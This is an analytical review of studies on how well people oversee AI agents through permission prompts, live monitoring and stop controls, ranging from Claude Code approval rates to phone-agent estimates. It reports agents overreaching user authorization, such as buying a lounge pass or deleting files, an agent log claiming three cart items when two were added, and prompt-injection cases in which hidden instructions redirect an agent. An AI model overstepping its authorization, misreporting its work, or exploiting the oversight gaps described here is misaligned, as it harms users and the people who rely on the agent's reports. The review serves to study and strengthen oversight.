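Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Two earlier Anthropic posts, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *How we contain Claude across products*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate is poor evidence for it because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe.

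If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who refuses only those 10 approves 99.0% of all prompts. One who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts and refuses nothing else approves 99.9%. Claude Code's users approve 97%, so they refuse 30 prompts in 1,000. At least 20 of those refusals must be of commands that were not dangerous, perhaps because the user wanted something done differently. The other 10 could include every dangerous command or none. A 97% approval rate would rule out the possibility that users catch every dangerous command only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

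The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they want.

Anthropic's better argument is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to turn Claude down. But a developer may reject a safe plan just to get a different one, so people would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with the same care.

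Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules for tools such as Python that allow nearly as much. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

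Some of these users have good reasons. A developer who runs the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach, has less need to check every step. Anthropic found that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. But people can't refuse commands they never see, so if a quarter of sessions ran without prompts and dangerous commands were spread evenly across all sessions, even perfect reviewers would catch only three quarters of the dangerous commands.

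Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about permission requests from AI agents. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

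However, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, skimming the other requests might do little harm. Someone who approves every file search without reading it could still stop the agent from deleting a database. Anthropic's experiment tested something close to this.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew the study was an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

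Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports how often either the testers or auto mode caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
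| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the three-week app-store experiment, in which students refused fewer risky apps as they saw more warnings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show that command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, some of the decline is due to differences between testers rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

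The 17% is at least as striking as the decline, because about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much time to tire. Years of dismissing dialogs may have made approval a habit. Or the testers may have assumed that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting, in which case approving was reasonable.

That second possibility is the study's main weakness. Testers had no files or money of their own at risk, and developers might take more care with real projects. But people who know someone is evaluating them often try harder than usual.

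Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study also can't show whether the same people would refuse every time. Suppose an agent made several harmful requests. If one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, the careful testers would refuse the first request and the others would approve them all. If instead every tester reads one prompt in seven at random, most would eventually refuse a request, though possibly too late.

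The 13.6% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands. Some of the 143 may have refused for reasons unrelated to danger. It is also unclear how well the testers understood the commands, and any who couldn't read them would have had to guess. The announcement's text calls the testers "professional testers", but the caption of a chart reproduced in Willison's (2026) comment on it, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers".

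Anthropic published these results while announcing that it would make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison, a software developer, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not produce safe behavior, but points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

The 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and real cases can be less clear. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and it missed 17% of them. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it let through some actions that went beyond what the user had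 authorized. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But developers could choose their mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

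Cursor, which makes another coding agent, has also made automated review the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them, but they don't report how often human reviewers catch problems.

### An everyday assistant that oversteps

Approving a coding agent's actions takes some expertise. Anthropic thinks approving each action can work for Claude Code only because its average user is a developer who can read commands, and warns that it may not work for people who can't. A phone agent can at least describe its actions in ordinary language.

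Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts of this kind on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

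Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. In the second, an AI model had screened the actions beforehand, letting eight necessary ones run and referring the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it.

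| Permission design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who had to approve each action distinguished between them, refusing about 60% of the overreaching actions but only 6% of the necessary ones. They spent an average of only eight seconds on each decision.

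Screening out routine actions did not make people more careful with the rest. This group had read in the instructions that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, and seven of the ten prompts they saw were for overreach. They still approved 46% of the overreach. Weinberger and Felt had hoped that fewer needless browser warnings would make people take the remaining ones more seriously. This study found no sign of that, although an 11-minute session gives people little time to tire of prompts.

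Standing rules stopped the least overreach. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and model screening was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and automatic action for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the automatic rules allowed 15. The assistant asked participants about the remaining 199, and they approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions it carried out under the rules.

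It isn't clear why this group approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, when people who had to approve every action approved only 40%. Selection explains part of the difference, because participants who firmly opposed something could choose "never" and then saw no prompts about it. But selection can't explain the gap in total protection, since the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt that setting rules had taken care of the risk, but the experiment didn't test that.

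Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. The gap was 25 points among participants recruited before then, so the later additions did not create it. But only 16 of those participants were in the rules group, which makes the estimate imprecise.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. One of the seven overreach actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call, and many may have been glad of the help. Only 21% allowed the assistant to announce publicly that they were traveling. Excluding the airport call raises the catch rate from 60% to 68% for this group and from 54% to 60% for the model-screened group.

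Before the task, all participants had said how an assistant should handle eight example situations, which gives a better idea of what they wanted. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action for which the participant had answered "never". Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. They might have changed their minds once they saw the details.

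For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked the two overreach actions without blocking anything useful. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not have known this when they set the rule. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in all.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that stopped the least overreach. Users' reported sense of control is therefore a poor measure of whether a permission system protects them.

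### Why the catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreach when they approved every action, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of this difference, because the testers stopped only about 17% even early on.

A more likely reason is that the two groups had different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and gave them nothing else to do. The testers were working on a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. In the brain-scanning experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, remembering a seven-digit code roughly tripled the share of permission warnings that people disregarded.

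The share of bad requests also differed. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 requests were bad, so anyone paying attention would soon learn that the assistant tended to overstep. In the other study, a tester might approve dozens of harmless commands before the single dangerous one. The wording differed too, and "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference mattered.

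Weaker evidence comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the average player missed one in three of them.

That rate would be a bad estimate for real work. The players chose to play, many probably after seeing the game on the technology forum Hacker News, and they knew they were supposed to catch threats. Time pressure may have made them careless, but the large number of threats probably made them suspicious. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

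Comparisons within the game are more useful, because players faced all the commands under the same conditions. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35.0% of commands that accessed files outside the task, such as stored passwords. Misses also became more common toward the end of a run, according to scalex.dev, although players may have been hurrying to finish before time ran out.

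Players who were looking for danger missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's testers could read commands about as well, most of them probably approved the dangerous one because they weren't looking for danger, rather than because they didn't understand the command.

### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Even attentive people can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what makes it harmful. The threat players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. The name sounds harmless, but the command runs whatever script the project has stored under "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script appeared in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but most players apparently didn't read it or didn't see the problem.

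Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's rule.

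The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four prompt designs. Everyone made 12 decisions, half about harmful requests. The first design briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it stated the consequence in a sentence (for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows) and linked that sentence to the steps that proved it.

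| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Instructions and stated consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People given more information caught more harmful requests and approved slightly fewer harmless ones. The advantage of stating the consequence over showing the log is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When harmful requests depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each design.

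Reviewing requests was the volunteers' only task, and half the requests were harmful, so people would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests in ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and a sentence about consequences won't help users who have stopped reading.

The most effective prompt also took people about twice as long to read as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 20 prompts a day would take 11 minutes, which may be enough to make people turn the prompts off.

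## Watching a running agent and stepping in

To use a stop control, the user has to be watching, spot the problem and act while the agent keeps working. There is no cue to decide, as there is with an approval prompt.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable, which is called automation complacency. People may therefore be paying little attention when a usually reliable agent makes a mistake. As Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recount in *Looks Fine to Me*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation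 fails.

### Do people stay to watch?

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI agents at a large technology company about their most recent waits for an agent to finish. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, but eleven said they switched to other work, and seven said they turned to their phone or social media.

Watching sometimes helped. One person saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most found the agent's running log hard to follow, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, said, "I basically trust it."

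Other interview studies had similar findings. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Eight of them wanted to leave it running and review the result later, largely because it was slow. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Salerno and colleagues found that people watch an agent less as they gain confidence in it, although one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories".

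Developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring either. They did some of their oversight before the agent started, revising its plan and steering it away from mistakes they could foresee.

All of this evidence comes from small groups of people describing their own habits, most of whom used agents at work. Phone owners may watch less, since an agent that orders groceries is supposed to free them to do something else, or they may watch more, since the agent spends their own money.

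### Glancing over from another task

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied people monitoring an agent while they did another task. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while a computer-use agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet in a window behind their work. The researchers had the agent enter two wrong scores in each column of 16. Participants earned three points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one. In pilot tests, smaller penalties had led people to overlook errors, while larger ones had discouraged them from using the agent at all.

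Participants tried three ways of following the agent, each in two eight-minute sessions.

| What participants could see | Average errors left in the spreadsheet | Task switches per session | Seconds spent watching per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's chat messages | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat, plus a small window with a text summary and a fixed colour | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Chat, plus Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

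Even with points at stake, people left the agent unwatched for most of each session. Multiplying the number of switches by the time per switch gives at most about three minutes of watching out of eight.

The small window with a fixed colour is the closest thing in these studies to a phone agent's activity indicator. It stayed visible while people worked on something else, and it summarised what the agent was doing. But it left almost as many errors as the chat alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. One participant said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and read the text at the same time.

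Sidekick roughly halved errors compared with chat alone, without significantly increasing the time people spent watching. It uses a second AI model to compare screenshots from before and after each action. As failed steps accumulate, its window turns from green to yellow, orange and finally red, at which point Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, it replays and summarises what happened in the meantime.

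Twenty-one of the 30 participants said the colours made the agent's state clear. But the window turned yellow only after more than three failed steps in a row, so a single wrong score might not have changed its colour. The summaries may have helped more with those errors, but the researchers tested all the features together, so they couldn't tell whether that was the case.

Some participants found Sidekick distracting, and one would have preferred "a simple, on-demand color cue". Participants used it for eight minutes at a time, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep responding to the colours after weeks of false alarms.

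### What makes people stop an agent

The best evidence that people do stop agents comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A dark pattern is an interface design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about dark patterns.

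The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Nobody had to stop a live agent in time, and skipping a video of a fictional purchase has no real consequences.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the trap an average of 85% of the time when supervising and 72% when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the trap either way. People did better as supervisors in the other ten and worse in the remaining two tasks.

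The agent accounts for some of this improvement. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 traps, so someone supervising those tasks could usually succeed by letting the video play. In the other five, it stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so those tasks are a better test of what the supervisor adds.

| Trap | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
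|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The average for these five tasks was 54% when supervising and 33% when working alone. Each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the individual rows are unreliable, but the overall difference is fairly large. Operator asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, which may have contributed. Participants almost always examined an action when asked to confirm it, so part of this result reflects how people respond to prompts rather than whether they stop the agent unprompted.

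Without a prompt, people mostly went along with what the agent did until something unexpected happened. For example, participants often ended the task when the agent skipped past the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The agent's behaviour was enough to make them suspicious, even if they didn't know what was wrong with the page.

This explains how people could avoid more dark patterns while noticing fewer of them. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, people said no 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing some of the actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did.

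Stopping on a vague suspicion can be good protection when little is lost by abandoning a task. But every site in this study contained a trap, so any decision to end the task counted as a success, even if the person had stopped for an unrelated reason. On ordinary sites, the same caution would end many harmless tasks, and the study had no trap-free sites to measure how many.

An agent that is going wrong also won't always look careless. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, some of the same researchers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, used 234 pages with malicious content that can make an agent change its behaviour or reveal private information to test six agents and 39 people. The people fell for many of the attacks too. Someone who would miss the malicious text while browsing has little chance of spotting it while watching an agent browse.

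### Preventing mistakes or correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people on live websites. The methods differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how involved the person was.

The choice of method affected how often agents took problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well people corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based methods, but people using those methods did not improve as much at stepping in successfully once such an action was visible.

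Prevention can still matter more than correction. Suppose an agent takes ten problematic actions in 100 tasks and users correct 30% of them, leaving seven. If planning halves the number of problematic actions and users still correct 30%, only 3.5 remain. Without planning, users would have to correct 65% to get the same result.

But planning can't cover everything. A user who approves a sensible plan to buy groceries has not anticipated a malicious instruction in a product review, so someone or something still has to notice when the agent departs from the plan.

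The participants' comments help explain why correcting was harder. Whether people stepped in depended partly on which controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgment. Tang and colleagues' participants had a cue that their judgment was needed when the agent skipped the terms and conditions. A stop button is always available and doesn't indicate which moments matter.

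### Errors that look like success

People can also miss an error when they have plenty of time to look for it. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks.

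Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, test it, edit it and question the agent for as long as they liked. The experiment is therefore more like reviewing a finished order than stopping one in progress, and reviewing should be easier.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In both rounds, average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for resolved ones. A user's feeling of having checked properly is therefore weak evidence that the agent's work is correct.

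Laziness doesn't explain most of the misses, since people did at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases, though, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total should have been zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. Similarly, a phone user might carefully check every item in a grocery order and never look at the delivery address.

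Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, although these groups are very small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

A visible failure might put people on guard, at least for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between.

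The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that one success was enough to undo this. This is consistent with human-factors research, but the evidence is weak. The 11 cases came from just six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, the adjustment can't do much to rule out difficulty as the cause.

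The 9% is also suspiciously low. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round resolved it 39% of the time. If extra caution had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Chance probably accounts for some of the drop below it.

There is better evidence that people improved after seeing their results. The researchers showed participants how they had done in the first round, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Participants did not check more often, but their checks more often led them to the defect. They had also had more practice by then, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is sensible in an experiment, but a phone owner whose last 50 orders arrived correctly has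 no such reason to look for traps.

### When the agent's own account is wrong

Users who return to a task often rely on the agent's log or summary of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with 12 employees of a large technology firm, who gave a computer-use agent three tasks to do at once. They could watch it, take over the browser or read its log afterwards.

Among runs that did not hit technical errors or run out of time, 1 of 9 pizza orders ended up wrong, as did 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the wrong pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the log. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

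The researchers later built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. These participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

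With only 12 people in each study, the results can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but they suggest that a clearer summary can reassure people without making them better at finding mistakes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that making an agent's behaviour visible does not by itself ensure effective oversight. It suggests showing users evidence from the system, such as screenshots or short video replays. A user could have noticed the missing item in a screenshot of the pizza cart, but only by counting the items.

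### How often users interrupt agents

Anthropic has measured how often people interrupt Claude Code in real work. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A turn is the work the agent does before handing control back to the user. Users with around 750 sessions behind them also let the agent run without any manual approval more often, in more than 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users.

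Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early. Anthropic adds, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting that setting to suit themselves.

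Many interruptions are a routine part of working with an agent. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

These categories don't include danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. So the interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many harmful actions users catch.

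Users may also have little time to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looked away for a minute as a turn began would miss all of it at least half the time. Few people would watch an agent through its longest turns. By January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. An agent that stops when it is uncertain lets the user step in without having to watch for the right moment. But this doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong, as it might be after following a malicious instruction.

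### How long a stop takes

None of these studies timed how quickly people stop a software agent once it goes wrong. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement, but for a robot. Thirty-three people asked the robot to put an object on a plate, such as a red bottle on a red plate, and watched it work. They knew they should say "stop" if it made a mistake. In a third of the trials it picked up the wrong object, and in another third it chose the wrong plate.

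People stopped the robot after an average of 5.1 seconds when it went for the wrong object and 15.2 seconds when it chose the wrong plate. Both times are counted from the start of the robot's action, so they include the time before people could see the mistake as well as the time they took to react. The wrong-plate time is longer mainly because the robot had to pick up the object first.

The times varied widely between people, from 2.4 to 12.7 seconds for the wrong object, even though everyone was standing in front of the robot with nothing else to do and errors were frequent. Someone who has to pick up a phone, open the agent's view and find the button would need longer.

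The researchers also tested whether people would stop the robot sooner if they could see what it was about to do. In half of the trials, its eyes displayed a picture of whatever it was looking at, which revealed the wrong plate well before the arm moved towards it. In those trials, people stopped the robot about 0.9 seconds sooner on average. A few stopped it around ten seconds sooner when it was heading for the wrong plate. Most seemed to notice the wrong target early but waited until the robot's arm movement confirmed it.

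People watching a slow robot can reasonably wait before stepping in, because a look in the wrong direction may mean nothing and they still have time to stop the robot once its arm moves. On a phone, the first action that confirms the agent is making a mistake may be the tap that sends the message or places the order.

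## What the studies share and what they predict for phone agents

In 2013, browser users left the page after 77% of Chrome's malware warnings and 93% of Firefox's. In 2026, Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. The warnings and the approval prompts both blocked the task until the person responded, so the difference can't be explained by people overlooking them. The table compares ten cases on other features that might explain it.

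| Case | Type of sign | Share really wrong | Times seen | Cost of heeding | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser malware warnings | Blocking | Nearly all | Not reported, probably few | One web page | Share of warnings heeded | 77% (Chrome), 93% (Firefox) |
| Chrome certificate warnings, 2013 | Blocking | Probably very few | Usually once a month or less | A page the user wanted | Share of warnings heeded | 30% |
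| App-store permission warnings (fixed design) | Blocking | 37% | About 71 in three weeks | Finding another app | Catch rate | 87%, falling to 55% |
| Everyday assistant, approving every action | Blocking | 39% | 18 in 11 minutes | An errand left undone | Catch rate | 60% |
| Agent requests with hidden histories | Blocking | 50% | 12 | A task left unfinished | Catch rate | 45% to 76%, by design |
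| Coding commands (Anthropic) | Blocking | One planted per session | A few to more than 50 | Delay to an assigned task | Catch rate | 14% |
| Webcam light | Passive | All | 2 | Not tested | Noticing rate | 45% at the computer, 5% on paper |
| Android dot | Passive | Half | 2 | Not tested | Unexpected use correctly reported | 5% |
| Status window with a fixed colour (Chang and colleagues) | Passive | 2 of every 16 entries | Two 8-minute sessions | Time away from scored arithmetic | Average errors left | 2.32, against 2.51 without it |
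| Finished programs (Dissanayake and colleagues) | None | A third silently wrong | 6 | Time spent testing | Silent defects resolved | 39% |

The figures in the results column can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Nearly all the malware warnings were right, so the share that users heeded is close to the share of attacks they avoided. For certificate warnings, the share heeded is almost no guide to how many attacks users avoided. The table omits cookie banners because there is no agreed way to count how many a person was wrong to accept.

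### Why people heeded malware warnings and approved dangerous commands

A malware warning appeared only after software had found a danger, so the user only needed to believe it. The dangerous command came in an ordinary permission prompt, so the tester had to read the command to spot the danger.

The two groups also learned different things from experience. If a share *b* of signs are real, a person sees on average (1 − *b*)/*b* harmless signs for each real one. That ratio is close to zero for malware warnings and about 1.6 at the 39% base rate of the everyday assistant study. At a base rate of 1%, it is 99, so approving turns out fine 99 times out of 100.

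The catch rates in the table roughly follow this pattern. When more than a third of requests were bad, people stopped 45% to 87% of the bad ones. When a whole session contained only one bad command, people stopped it 14% of the time. These rates come from only four studies, which also differed in many other ways.

The studies also differ in what people stood to lose. People who ignored a malware warning risked their own computers, while the testers had nothing of their own at risk and could delay the work they had agreed to do by refusing a command. The 14% figure may therefore understate how well they would protect their own files.

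A high base rate doesn't help if few people notice the indicator. The webcam light came on only for recordings that people did not expect, but just 5% noticed it during the paper task.

### What the data can't separate

Rare problems and frequent repetition usually occur together, because people who rarely see a bad request answer many good ones in between. None of these studies varied the two independently. An experiment could do so by showing one group 10 prompts, including one bad request, and another group 50 prompts, including five. Bad requests would make up 10% of the prompts in both groups, so any difference between the groups would come from repetition.

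The studies also can't show why testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, because old habits, low stakes, trust in the agent and trouble reading the commands could each lead to approval.

We also can't tell how much of the malware result comes from the page design. The malware warning filled the screen and advised people to leave, while the permission prompt recommended nothing. Chrome's redesign of its certificate warning changed people's decisions mostly through layout.

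### Estimate 1: an agent starts unexpectedly

No study gives the chance that an owner will notice an agent starting work they didn't ask for, but the webcam experiments give noticing rates for people who were using a device and for people who were busy beside it.

The first input is an assumption that the owner is using the phone 30% of the time, or nearly five hours of a 16-hour waking day. The other inputs are the rates at which participants in the webcam experiments noticed the small light and the blinking on-screen symbol, both at the computer and during the paper task.

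- Small light: 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 17%
- On-screen symbol: 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.59 = 69%

The light and symbol figures come from different experiments, but this hardly matters, because the rates from the second experiment's light-only group give 16% instead of 17%.

A bigger problem is that a phone that isn't in use is often in a pocket, in a bag or face down on a table, where its screen can't be seen. In the paper task, by contrast, the laptop was open in front of people, who could have looked up and seen the signal. The next table splits the unused 70% into time in view and time out of view, using an assumed ratio.

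| Where the phone is when not in use | Small light | On-screen symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Always in view | 17% | 69% |
| In view for 20% of the day, out of view for 50% | 14.5% | 40% |
| Never in view | 13.5% | 28% |

The symbol loses far more than the light because most of its advantage came from being noticed by people who were doing something else. A sound or vibration could alert some owners whose phone is out of sight, but the webcam study gives no rate for either.

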